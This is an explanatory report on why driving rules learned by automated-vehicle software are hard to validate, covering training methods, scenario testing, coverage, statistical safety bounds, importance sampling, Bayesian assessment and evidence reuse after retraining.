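# Why driving rules learned by software are hard to validate with scenario tests

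## How driving software acquires its rules and what a scenario test checks

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver. Its driving policy maps what the car perceives to what it does. Engineers used to write most of this policy by hand, but they increasingly train it on recorded driving, in simulation, or on data from cars already in service. They then test the result in scenarios, which are short episodes of traffic with a verdict at the end.

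Suppose a robotaxi in the United States comes up behind a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. A hand-written rule for this takes a few lines of code. If the perception software reports a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended arm, the car stops and stays stopped until the lights are off and the arm is in. A tester can see from the rule which conditions to vary (lights without the arm, the arm without lights, a bus on the far side of a divided road). The rule can still fail because an engineer forgot a case or a camera missed the arm, but someone can then find the line of code or the detector at fault.

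A learned rule for the same bus might start from thousands of recordings of people driving up to school buses. A training program adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until its output resembles what those drivers did. Afterwards the car stops for the buses in the recordings, and probably for most others, but finding out which feature of the scene makes it stop is much harder. The arm, the lights, the yellow paint and the queue of waiting cars nearly always appear together in the recordings, so a network that responded to any one of them would have scored about equally well.

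A "learned rule" here means a regular way of acting that training produced, whether or not anyone can read it. Not long ago, many specialists would not have counted traffic laws as learned rules. In *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Concas, Nurminen and colleagues (2020) held that software cannot simply infer traffic laws from training and that engineers should hard-code them.

### Three forms of learned rule

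Some learned rules take the form of text. An algorithm can grow a decision tree from data, or mine recorded drives for a logical formula such as "after a cut-in, the gap recovers to two seconds within five seconds". A language model can also write the rule as a program, as in *ADRD* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The system first turns the lanes, positions and speeds of a simulated motorway into a written description. A language-model module, the Planner, uses this description to draft driving tactics, each with a name, conditions of use and a priority. One tactic applies when the car ahead is much too close and the gap is closing fast. The car checks the neighbouring lane, preferring the left, and moves over if there is safe room; otherwise it brakes. A second module turns the tactics into a decision tree in Python. When the simulated car crashes, a third module uses the recent paths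 of all the vehicles to work out whether the tactic or the code was at fault, and sends back advice for the next draft.

The result is a learned rule that an engineer can read and edit. But ADRD is a research system, tested in a simulator that supplies clean data about the traffic instead of camera images. Readable code also solves only part of the problem, because a threshold can be easy to read and still be wrong.

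Other learned rules exist only in a network's weights, as in the driving software built by the British company Wayve. According to IoT Insider, Wayve's system uses end-to-end machine learning to turn sensor data into driving decisions, without relying heavily on detailed maps or hand-coded rules. It now carries Uber passengers in London, with a licensed driver on board to supervise. If such a car stops for a school bus, engineers can't look up a line of code that explains why.

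Hybrids combine the two, typically by feeding a learned predictor's output into rules written by people. Waymo, which has the most driverless mileage described here, is somewhere in this group. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large trained model that predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car, and a separate onboard layer that verifies each path. That layer applies hard physical limits and traffic laws, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), but Waymo also calls it AI-based, so the line between written and learned rules is unclear even there.

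A hybrid system can fail because of how its parts interact. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted the intentions of other road users. An older feature, meant to keep the cars from blocking buses, then sent some of them past stopped school buses, as Waymo reported to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo did not state in the report which of the two parts was learned. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so testing it with the old predictions would not have revealed the problem.

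### How training produces a driving policy

Imitation is the most direct method. Engineers collect recordings that pair a situation with what a driver did in it, and the training program adjusts the network to shrink the difference between its output and the driver's action. The trained network picks up the drivers' good and bad habits. Competent drivers seldom get into near-collisions, so the recordings contain few examples of how to escape one. A small error can also put the car in a position that no recorded driver was in, where the network has less relevant training data for choosing its next action. Waymo relied heavily on manual driving data in its earlier years and now has far more mileage from its own driverless cars.

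In reinforcement learning, the policy drives in a simulator and learns from a score instead of being shown the right action. The score might be positive for progress, slightly negative for harsh braking and strongly negative for a collision. Over many repetitions, the training program makes actions that led to higher total scores more likely. Engineers choose how to score the driving, and the policy's rules are whatever behavior earns a high score in that simulator. If the score omits a behavior, such as waiting for a school bus when no child is in view, training does not favor it. Waymo trains its driving software partly this way, with rewards and penalties in simulated traffic.

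Self-play is reinforcement learning in which copies of the policy, from the current version or earlier ones, also control the other road users. At first they all drive badly. As the policy improves, so does the traffic around it, so the policy keeps encountering new problems without anyone having to script them or record human driving. The policy learns to drive among its own copies, and how well that carries over to driving among people has to be tested by experiment, which this report discusses with the other simulation results.

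### Retraining between releases, and learning on the road

A trained policy can change in two ways after it enters service. In retraining, engineers train the model again on new or reweighted data and release the result as a new version. In online learning, the model changes while the car is in use, without a new release. A retrained version stays fixed from its tests until it is replaced, so the test results at least come from the same software that is on the road. With online learning, after the first update the car runs a different model from the one that passed the tests.

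People call both online and offline learning "self-learning". The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, meant online learning when it listed "Self-learning functions in operation not allowed" among its positions on vehicle AI in slides presented at a United Nations forum (FIA, 2021). Press reports are less precise. The Daily Upside's *Nvidia and Softbank-Backed Self-Driving Startup Races Toward Market* describes Wayve's software as designed to "learn to drive while driving". An early Wayve system did something fairly close to that in a demonstration, learning to drive in a day from camera footage, with occasional corrections by a safety driver. But Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* puts the company's present training data at tens of petabytes, which suggests that training now happens in a data centre rather than in the car.

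Robotaxi companies' own documents describe how they retrain their software and check new versions before release. At Waymo, an automated evaluator called the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records. Other software labels the events and generates better alternatives, and engineers retrain the models on them. The new version then goes through simulation and reaches the cars only after a safety review has found no unreasonable risk. Motional, a robotaxi company backed by Hyundai, builds and tests software daily, promotes promising builds to release candidates and puts the best of those through a longer validation campaign. Each major release goes through 15 years' worth of simulated driving, and a safety board decides whether to release software, according to Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026). Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox updates its safety case, the structured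 argument that the system is acceptably safe, before any safety-relevant release, according to a Zoox text that CleanTechnica reposted as *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026).

The three companies' release gates imply that their cars never learn on the road, since a model that altered itself between releases would bypass the gates. None of the companies states this in these documents. A Zoox recall filing with NHTSA describes an update that went through such a gate after an incident in May 2025. Zoox paused its driverless cars and found the cause, and its engineers changed the software and tested the change in simulation and on vehicles by 15 May. Zoox then put the update through its clearance process and installed it across the affected fleet on 21 May.

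Regulators have tended towards the same view. In the United Nations working party that drafts rules for automated vehicles, the carmakers' representative supported requiring approval before deployment for new versions of AI software relevant to a vehicle's certification. Another expert said that such software would have to be frozen and tested first, according to the minutes in UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Guidance that the parent body adopted two years later, summarised in UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), recommends that AI updates not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. The effect of this recommendation depends heavily on what counts as significant, because retraining can change behaviour that nobody meant to change.

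### What goes into a scenario test

A scenario describes a road, the road users on it and what they do over time. Testers work with scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in ordinary words. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range of values. A concrete scenario fixes every parameter at a single value, which testers must do before they can run the scenario on a computer or a test track.

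The operational design domain (ODD) is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the company intends the system to drive. It determines which scenarios belong in the test set. A robotaxi confined to city streets doesn't need a test in which another vehicle cuts in at 120 km/h, but one that will work in Pittsburgh needs tests in snow.

Someone has to pick specific values from the ranges before a test can run. ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, part of a widely used standard for describing scenarios, lists predefined steps, a distribution function and random choice as ways to do this. Zoox uses an optimiser to search for the conditions under which a simulated collision is most likely, then generates variations around them. This search over-represents dangerous situations, so Zoox weights the results by how often its fleet meets those situations in real driving.

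The simulator then plays the scenario. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what happens next. If the car brakes, it slows, and the software's next inputs come from the car's new position. The alternative is to feed the software a fixed recording and score its outputs, for example by comparing its braking command with the human driver's. Those outputs don't affect later inputs, so a slight drift towards the kerb never builds up until the car mounts the pavement.

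Many replay tests sit between the two. The simulated car moves freely while the traffic around it repeats its recorded motion. If the new version brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the vehicle behind doesn't react and may hit it. The test then reports a crash that a real driver would have avoided. The test can also miss a crash, because a recorded driver makes way for a manoeuvre that the new version never began. Waymo considers this kind of replay insufficient and simulates traffic that responds. Motional and Zoox both use replayed events alongside synthetic scenarios. Replay is still useful because real logs contain complicated interactions between road users that few people would think to script.

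The last part of a scenario test is the test oracle, the means of deciding whether the behaviour was right or wrong. A scenario becomes a test case only when it has an oracle. The BSI standard *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* lists expected results among the necessary characteristics of a test case, along with objectives, inputs and steps. It is easy to write an oracle for a collision, but harder to write one for how long a car should wait beside a school bus whose lights have gone off while its stop arm is still out.

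Companies fill the gap in different ways. For rare emergencies, Zoox requires its robotaxi to do at least as well in simulation as a nominal human driver. Waymo assesses driving quality with a trained model called the Critic, and says that without a good critic the driver would risk "grading its own homework". But Waymo builds the driver, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model. An error in that model could in principle appear in all three, and faulty driving would then pass the test meant to catch it. Waymo also uses human experts and several other evaluation methods, which should lower that risk, though it is hard to tell from outside by how much.

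### One cut-in from description to verdict

Hungar (2018) presents the functional scenario as a storyboard in *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing*. The car under test, E, drives in the right lane behind another vehicle. A car C approaches in the left lane, overtakes E and moves into the right lane in front of it.

A test tool needs this defined more strictly. The *Vehicle Cut In evaluation scenario* from Foretellix, which makes such tools, requires a road with at least two lanes in the same direction and has the two vehicles start in different lanes. Someone then has to choose the ranges. In Foretellix's *Lead Vehicle With Cut In evaluation scenario*, the distance between the two cars can be anywhere from 0 to 100 metres by default. The narrower numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any authority's rules.

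| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of E | 20 to 30 m/s | 25 m/s (90 km/h) |
| Speed of C as it enters E's lane | 15 to 30 m/s | 17 m/s |
| Gap between C and E at that moment | 10 to 40 m | 15 m |
| Road surface | dry or wet | dry |

In this example, the oracle passes a run if the cars do not touch, the gap between them never falls below 2 metres, and E never brakes harder than 6 m/s². The braking limit protects whoever is behind E.

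When the simulator starts, C moves over and holds its speed, with E closing on it at 8 m/s. The software takes half a second to respond, during which the gap shrinks by 4 metres. It then brakes at 4 m/s², and E closes another 8²/(2 × 4) = 8 metres before the speeds match. The smallest gap is 15 − 4 − 8 = 3 metres, and the software passes the test.

If C enters at 10 metres instead, the same response ends in a collision. If E brakes harder, at the permitted 6 m/s², it closes 4 metres of the gap during the half-second delay and about 5.3 metres while braking, which leaves 0.7 metres. The cars would not touch, but the test would still record a failure. With that delay, no amount of braking satisfies all the criteria. The tester has to decide whether the software reacted too slowly, whether it should have hung back when C drew level, or whether no driver could have met the criterion. One way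 to decide is to compare the software with a human driver, as Zoox does.

If E followed a hand-written rule that always braked at 4 m/s² after half a second, the smallest gap at these speeds would be the starting gap minus 12 metres. A tester could work out that E would pass at any starting gap of 14 metres or more, and would hardly need to run the cases in between. A neural network has no such formula, because it computes the delay and the braking from the whole scene. Both may differ at 17 metres, or at 15 metres when C is a white van against a bright sky.

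Scenario tests will always leave nearly all driving situations untried, so anyone relying on a set of passes has to infer how the software will handle the rest. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the intergovernmental transport body ITF, finds that scenario tests can give assurance for common situations but may struggle with rare ones, for which data are scarce. It also warns that manufacturers may fit their software to scenarios they know in advance, and recommends that authorities keep changing and randomising them. Engineers can add the failed run at 10 metres to the training data and retrain, but the next version may have learned to handle cut-ins in general or only that one, and it may have lost something that the old version did well. Engineers therefore need separate evidence that retraining has corrected the error.

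## How many scenarios a safety claim needs

The cut-in test had four parameters. A fuller version would have ten, adding lane width, rain, the sun's angle, the other vehicle's colour and size, and how sharply it steers. If testers try five values of each, this one logical scenario has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 concrete scenarios. Simulating them one after another at a minute each would take about 18.6 years. A company can divide the work among thousands of computers, but each further parameter multiplies the work by five, and a robotaxi's test set includes many other logical scenarios.

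### Covering pairs of values

Software testers often shorten such lists by pairwise testing. They make sure that any two values of two different parameters occur together in at least one test, but don't run every combination of ten values. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so the tests must cover 1,125 value pairs. Each test covers 45 of them. Two parameters alone need 25 tests, and a few dozen are enough for all ten.

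Testing every pair of values works well if failures depend on one or two conditions, such as a short gap on a wet road. It can miss a failure that needs three, such as a white van, a low sun behind it and a gap of 15 metres. Ten conditions with five values each give 15,000 triples of values, and a set of 40 tests contains at most 4,800 of them.

Even the full list of 9.8 million scenarios leaves out everything between the chosen values. If the gap is tested at 10, 17.5, 25, 32.5 and 40 metres, a neural network could pass at 17.5 and 25 but fail between 20 and 22. This spacing matters little when testing the hand-written braking rule, but other hand-written software can also fail between tested values. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that engineers cannot assume continuity when they validate software, because its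 failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events.

Coverage also doesn't measure risk. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that a tester who reaches 100% coverage by some criterion still does not know how likely the car is to crash in the next scenario it meets.

### The bound from a clean run of random tests

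To estimate that risk, testers need the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in real driving. The probability of failure per scenario (pfs) is the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from this profile.

Suppose the pfs is p and the testers draw n scenarios independently. The chance that the system passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes, so the testers can look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

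(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n passes and no failures, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the pfs is below 3/n. To claim a pfs below one in a million with the same confidence, they need about three million passes and no failures.

The formula does not depend on the number of parameters. Three million random scenarios are fewer than a third of the combinations in the cut-in grid, yet they support a statement about risk that running the whole grid would not. The "95% confidence" means only that if the pfs were above the bound, a run this long without a failure would happen at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the software is good enough.

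If the system fails once during testing, the testers must calculate the probability of at most one failure, and the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.74/n. The same claim of one in a million then needs 4.74 million scenarios, or 6.3 million after two failures. These figures apply only if the engineers don't change the software. If they fix it, they have a different system, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) notes that a redesign after a failure could make the data collected so far obsolete.

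The formula also requires the scenarios to be independent of one another, and in driving they often aren't. A bank of fog can cause one mistake after another, so a thousand scenarios from one foggy morning carry less information than a thousand from different days. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) worked out how much this matters when an assessor only doubts independence. They found that assuming independence does no harm in some cases but makes the claim too optimistic in others. They also found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in a system can become less confident after a long run of successes, because the successes may only mean that outcomes come in streaks.

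### The same formula applied to miles

The best-known number in this field comes from applying 3/n to miles and deaths instead of scenarios and failures. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance an automated fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published this figure in 2016, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues used it as their point of comparison in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

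This reasoning predates automated cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission, or about one failure every ten billion hours. On average, a single unit would run for about 1.1 million years before failing, and 10,000 units tested together would run for 114 years before one of them failed.

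Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by studying what happens when engineers fix faults as they test. In data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. It had grown less than fourfold, while total test time had grown almost twelvefold. Testing probably reveals the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and removes less risk.

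RAND's figure of 275 million miles is now within reach of a large operator. Waymo's fleet has passed 200 million driverless miles, although it drove them with a succession of software versions. The number of miles is hardly an obstacle in simulation, where Waymo had driven more than ten billion by 2020, over thirty times the RAND figure. But simulated miles support a claim about road safety only to the extent that the car fails as often in the simulator as it would on the road.

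### Why hand-picked scenarios give no such bound

Suppose a company passes a million tests, spread evenly over 100 logical scenarios, and draws the parameter values within each one at their natural frequencies. Applying 3/n to the total would give a pfs below three in a million. But without an operational profile, the company can't rule out that nearly all real driving falls into one of the 100 scenarios. Only the 10,000 tests of that scenario would then bear on the risk, and the bound would be three in ten thousand, a hundred times weaker.

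If the company knows that no type makes up more than 5% of driving, the bound falls to 3 × 0.05/10,000, or fifteen in a million. Scenario tests can therefore support a risk estimate, as long as the tester knows how often each logical scenario occurs and how often different values occur within it. A tester who picks the values by hand because they look instructive can't make that estimate, and no weighting can make up for a type of situation that is missing from the list.

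Working out the operational profile is a research problem in itself, because the profile covers every combination of road, weather and traffic in the operational design domain (ODD) and changes whenever a city digs up a street.

### When scenario tests beat mileage

Scenario tests may still be the better way to find faults, even where they are a poor way to estimate risk. Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a small model to work out when this is so. They treat mileage as a random draw of scenarios from the operational profile. For scenario tests, they split the pfs by logical scenario:

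pfs = θ₁ × Op₁ + θ₂ × Op₂ + … + θₙ × Opₙ

Here Op₁ is the share of real driving that falls into the first logical scenario, θ₁ is the chance of failure within it, and so on.

In the model, the software then has a single fault, which causes a failure in a fraction q of real scenarios. If any test reveals the fault, engineers remove it and the pfs drops to zero; otherwise the pfs stays at q. After t random tests, the expected pfs is q(1 − q)ᵗ. After scenario tests, it is q times the chance that they all missed the fault.

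If the fault can show up in any type of situation, as a camera problem might, scenario tests work better than random tests whenever a designed test is more likely to reveal the fault than a random one. This is often true, but not guaranteed. If the fault sits inside one logical scenario and the testers divide their effort equally among scenarios, which method works better depends on how common that situation is on the road. The numbers below are illustrative and based on 10,000 tests and 100 logical scenarios.

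| | Fault in a rare situation | Fault in a common situation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real driving | 0.1% | 20% |
| Chance of failure within it | 2% | 0.1% |
| pfs before testing | 20 in a million | 200 in a million |
| Chance that random tests find the fault | 18% | 86% |
| Chance that scenario tests find it | 87% | 10% |

In the second column, the fault can appear in only 1 of every 100 scenario tests, but in a fifth of random tests. The fault that random testing finds more easily is also ten times as dangerous. A company could therefore find many faults with well-designed scenarios and make its cars hardly any safer, if each fault would have caused a failure only once in 5,000 years.

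The model rests on the generous assumption that each fix removes the whole fault and adds no new one. Littlewood and Strigini had already objected to this assumption in models of ordinary software, because there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. The assumption is even harder to defend when the fix is to retrain a network on the failed cases.

### What a simulator must share with the road

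A simulated pfs can stand in for a real one only if the car fails at about the same rate in simulation as in reality when it meets the same mix of scenarios. Zhao and colleagues (2025) turned this into a test they call risk estimation fidelity. The tester sets a tolerance and a confidence level, and the simulator passes if the two estimated failure rates are within the tolerance of each other with at least that confidence.

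In the worked example, the car has 17 near-misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%), and the simulator produces 45 in 2,000 (2.25%). The chance that the two rates agree to within two percentage points is 83%, short of the required 95%. Doubling the simulated runs raises it only to 91%, because more runs reduce the random error but not the simulator's own bias. The engineers then improve the simulator, which now produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) and just passes. They then run 50,000 scenarios and obtain a rate between 2.7% and 3.0%.

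That last interval describes only the simulator's failure rate. The road estimate still rests on 17 events and could plausibly be anything from about 2% to 5%. The test also works only if there are near-misses to count. With a pfs of one in a million, 500 road scenarios would almost certainly contain no failure, and a simulator in which the car never failed would look like a perfect match. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that trust in a simulator must also rest on how good its physical models are and how well it was developed. Two simulators can also match the road's failure rate yet make the car fail in quite different situations.

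### Making rare events common, and correcting for it

Importance sampling is the standard way to estimate risk from fewer runs. The tester makes dangerous scenarios more frequent in the simulator, then weights each result to correct for the change in frequency.

Suppose hard cut-ins make up one in 10,000 real scenarios, and the tester raises their share to one in two. Each hard cut-in gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Out of 10,000 runs, 5,000 are hard cut-ins, and the car fails in 50 of those and in none of the ordinary scenarios. The estimated pfs is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in a million. A tester who drew scenarios at their natural frequency would need about 50 million runs to see as many failures.

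Zoox's weighted search for collisions works in a similar way. Importance sampling is mathematically sound, but it needs a trustworthy model of how often events happen. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) lists validated simulation models among the typical requirements of such accelerated methods.

The tests can miss failures caused by anything the tester did not think to exaggerate. Suppose the car in this example also fails in one of every 100,000 ordinary scenarios. The 5,000 ordinary runs have a 95% chance of missing this failure. In that case, the estimate would stay at one in a million, with a small margin of error, when the true pfs is eleven in a million. If the sampling model never generates some situation, such as a school bus with its lights off and its stop arm still out, no number of runs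 will reveal a failure there. Search tools find many failures in simulated drivers, but only in situations that the simulator can produce.

Henry Liu and Shuo Feng call the underlying difficulty the "curse of rarity". Safety-critical events are so rare, and driving has so many variables, that most of the available data contain very little information about those events. This affects training as well as testing. If one recorded scenario in a million is dangerous, a training batch of 1,000 will contain no dangerous scenario 99.9% of the time, and the network's weights will change only in response to ordinary driving. An engineer can write a rule for a stopped school bus in about the same few lines whether the car meets one every day or once a year, but training the rule requires examples. Engineers can oversample the rare events or synthesise new ones, but they again have to know which events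 to add.

### What retraining does to the count

The n in 3/n counts passes by one version of the software, so it returns to zero after retraining. According to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), under the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, past operation counts as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use.

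The company can rerun all its simulated tests on the new version, and the main constraint is money, but the scenarios have to be fresh. If engineers trained the new version on scenarios the old one failed, those scenarios are no longer a random sample for the new version, and passing them gives no 3/n bound.

Road miles take far longer to replace. A fleet that drives five million miles a week needs 55 weeks to reach 275 million, and few companies would leave their software unchanged for that long.

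Zhao and colleagues (2020) advise against basing a safety decision on a trend of fewer interventions by safety drivers with each release. The trend can fall overall even if some updates made the software worse, and a forecast based on it would not reflect a bad update until the next failure. Interventions are also a poor measure of danger, because they depend on how alert the safety driver is and how much that person trusts the car. As the software improves, drivers may watch it less closely and intervene less often for that reason alone.

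### Starting from a belief and assuming the worst about the rest

Requiring 275 million miles for every release would make validation hopeless, and it would leave out what engineers know before the first mile. Bayesian inference lets an assessor start with a prior, a set of beliefs about the failure rate, and update it as results come in. But an ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody has evidence that detailed, so the assessor has to invent some of the prior, and when there are few or no failures, the invented part can determine the answer.

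Conservative Bayesian inference only requires the assessor to state prior beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that this system meets its design goal". Many priors fit that statement. The assessor calculates the result for the least favourable of them, so a convenient choice of prior can't inflate the final confidence.

In an example from Zhao and colleagues (2020), a car is designed to be 100 times safer than human drivers, but the claim to prove is only that it is as safe as they are. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the car meets the design goal, the least favourable prior gives 90% probability to a car that only just meets it and 10% to a car that is only just worse than human drivers. The odds in favour of the safe car are then 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by about 2.1, which takes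 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor starts with 10% confidence, the odds are 1 to 9, the evidence has to multiply them by 171, and the car must drive 476 million miles without a death.

The reduction from RAND's 275 million miles thus comes entirely from the belief, which someone has to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem, free of machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional means and that brings the car to a safe stop when the main software fails. That is reasonable for a car with such a subsystem, but when software learns everything end to end, it's hard to see what would justify 90% confidence in such an ambitious goal before road testing.

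After a failure, the conservative method also requires many more miles than a Bayesian calculation that starts with every failure rate equally likely. For a stricter claim of about four deaths per billion miles, if one death occurs, the conservative method requires 3.88 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence, while the other calculation requires 1.15 billion.

A safety claim can be wrong if the test records don't distinguish between types of error. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log contains only the total of four errors, an assessor who tries to use that total conservatively can still make a dangerously optimistic claim.

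A company can also start with a smaller claim, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) proposed in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. The company first claims only that a small deployment will probably stay free of accidents for a limited period. If it does, that record supports a somewhat larger claim for the next stage. This limits the risk at each stage, but it does not show at the outset that the car is as safe as a good human driver.

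### Carrying evidence over to a changed system

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor count some of the old evidence after a change, if the assessor can estimate how likely it is that the change did no harm. This seems less wasteful than discarding all of that evidence and less rash than counting all of it.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works through a case in which the software stays the same but the season changes. A car has driven through autumn and winter, and the company wants to make a claim about its safety in spring and summer. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of driving in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones. The example uses this difference to motivate 90% confidence that the car is at least as safe in the new season. The assessor is 80% confident that the pfs is below one in 10,000 in each season,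 and wants to show that it is below one in 1,000 in the warmer months.

On these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season replace about 120 from the new one. After 200 passes in the new season, including those 1,000 scenarios raises the confidence from 84% to about 90%, and more scenarios from the old season add little. This ratio of roughly eight to one depends on inputs chosen for illustration, and it doesn't apply to retrained software. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes for future work.

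Earlier papers did consider changed software. In the 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues, an old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which was enough to support the claim about human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million, far more than the old version drove. The last figure is so high because, in this calculation, the assessor no longer has a direct reason to believe that the new version meets the design goal and relies entirely on the comparison with the old one.

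Salako and colleagues examined what could justify such a comparison. The new version might be the old one with known defects removed or a safety monitor added. The assessor's remaining doubt should reflect how often similar changes have made things worse. If the assessor is 95% confident that the new version is an improvement, the old version's failure-free runs support the new one up to roughly 500 million runs, then begin to count against it. This happens because the assessor's confidence still allows that the new version could be bad precisely in the case where the old one was extremely safe, and more evidence for that case gives this possibility more weight.

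Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, removed the oddity with a stronger condition called unconditional improvement. The assessor must be able to say that the new version is probably at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one was. Evidence from the old version then never counts against the new one. But even with unlimited failure-free driving by the old version, the guaranteed confidence in the new one, before it has driven at all, is no higher than the assessor's confidence in the improvement. If that confidence is 90%, the odds are again 9 to 1, and for the same goal and claim as before, the new version must drive the same 69 million miles.

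An added monitor can plausibly meet this condition, and so can a design change that engineers have analysed and shown to be safer. A change made to improve performance, such as retraining for smoother braking or quicker merging, doesn't automatically qualify. Retraining to correct a known failure is more likely to qualify, but in experiments, retrained models have made errors in cases their predecessors handled correctly.

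A company could try to argue from its own record that retraining rarely does harm. By the same formula, it would need 59 past retrainings, none of them harmful, to say with 95% confidence that fewer than one in twenty does harm. It would also have to know that none of the 59 had made rare failures more frequent, which it can't easily measure.

### Where learned software is worse off

The 3/n bound doesn't depend on how the software works inside, so it would be the same if every line were hand-written. The need for an operational profile isn't specific to machine learning either. Littlewood and Strigini were writing about complex systems of all kinds, and they thought the same functions might be just as hard to validate if built in hardware.

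Engineers can support the hand-written braking rule with more than test results, since a short calculation could replace most of the tests. If an engineer changes the braking force in that rule, they can trace which other parts of the program use the number and argue that the rest will behave as before. Retraining a network can adjust weights that it uses in every situation, so an engineer has no comparable way to identify what stayed the same. For a learned rule, it is therefore harder to justify both the belief held before testing and the confidence that a change did no harm. In the conservative calculations, these two numbers determine whether the requirement is tens or hundreds of millions of miles.

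Some learned rules are easier to validate than others. An engineer can analyse a decision tree written by a language model much as they would one written by a colleague. Adding a simple monitor around a neural network can also restore some of the lost confidence, provided that the monitor doesn't rely on the same perception software and fail to detect the same objects. But retraining changes the mistakes that the network makes, so a monitor that worked well with the previous version may face situations that its own tests never included.

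## Why passing tests does not reveal which rule was learned

Testers of hand-written software save work by sorting inputs into equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs that the program handles in the same way. If the bus rule takes effect 50 metres before the bus, the same code handles every distance below 50 metres. A tester can therefore try one distance well inside the range, one well outside it and a few at the edge, where programmers easily confuse "less than" with "at most". A pass at 20 metres is good evidence about 21 metres, and a tester who suspects an exception at 21 metres can look for it in the code.

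A neural network offers no such division. Utesch, Brandies and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Towards behaviour based testing to understand the black box of autonomous cars* that a network's source code describes how it learns, not how it will react in a given situation, and that two scenes that look identical to a person can be very different inputs to the network. Many networks do have classes in a technical sense. They consist of simple units, each of which is either on or off for a given input, and the output follows a linear formula as long as the on-off pattern stays the same. But 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, a 91-digit number, so testing one input from each is infeasible.

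Damm and Galbas (2018), in *Exploiting Learning and Scenario-based Specification Languages for the Verification and Validation*, were more optimistic. They argued that people could not learn to drive if traffic had no underlying structure, so the endless variety of situations should fall into a finite number of classes. For a lane change, the classes might be a gap that is large enough, a gap that only a skilled driver could use, and no usable gap.

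To find the classes, Damm and Galbas proposed starting with a list of known hazards and searching a database of recorded traffic for accidents that those hazards don't explain. For example, "wet road" doesn't explain why one car slid into a tree on a bend and others didn't, so the algorithm narrows it to water deep enough for aquaplaning. It repeats this until the list explains the recorded accidents at a chosen level of confidence. Damm and Galbas first assumed that the car perceives everything correctly, then proposed repeating the process to learn when each type of sensor fails.

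A tester can generalise from one passed test only to situations that the network handles alike. Nothing in training guarantees that these are the situations a scenario catalogue groups together, even if the catalogue describes well what makes traffic dangerous. For example, the network may merge into one gap and brake for another when both are large enough.

### Two rules that pass the same tests

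Suppose a network could have learned either of two rules for the school bus. Under the signal rule, the car stops when the bus's lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. Under the queue rule, the car stops when other cars have stopped.

| Bus's signals | Other cars | Car with the signal rule | Car with the queue rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Stopped | Stops | Stops |
| Off | Moving | Drives on | Drives on |
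| On | None | Stops | Drives round the bus |
| Off | Stopped, with room to pass | Drives on | Stops |

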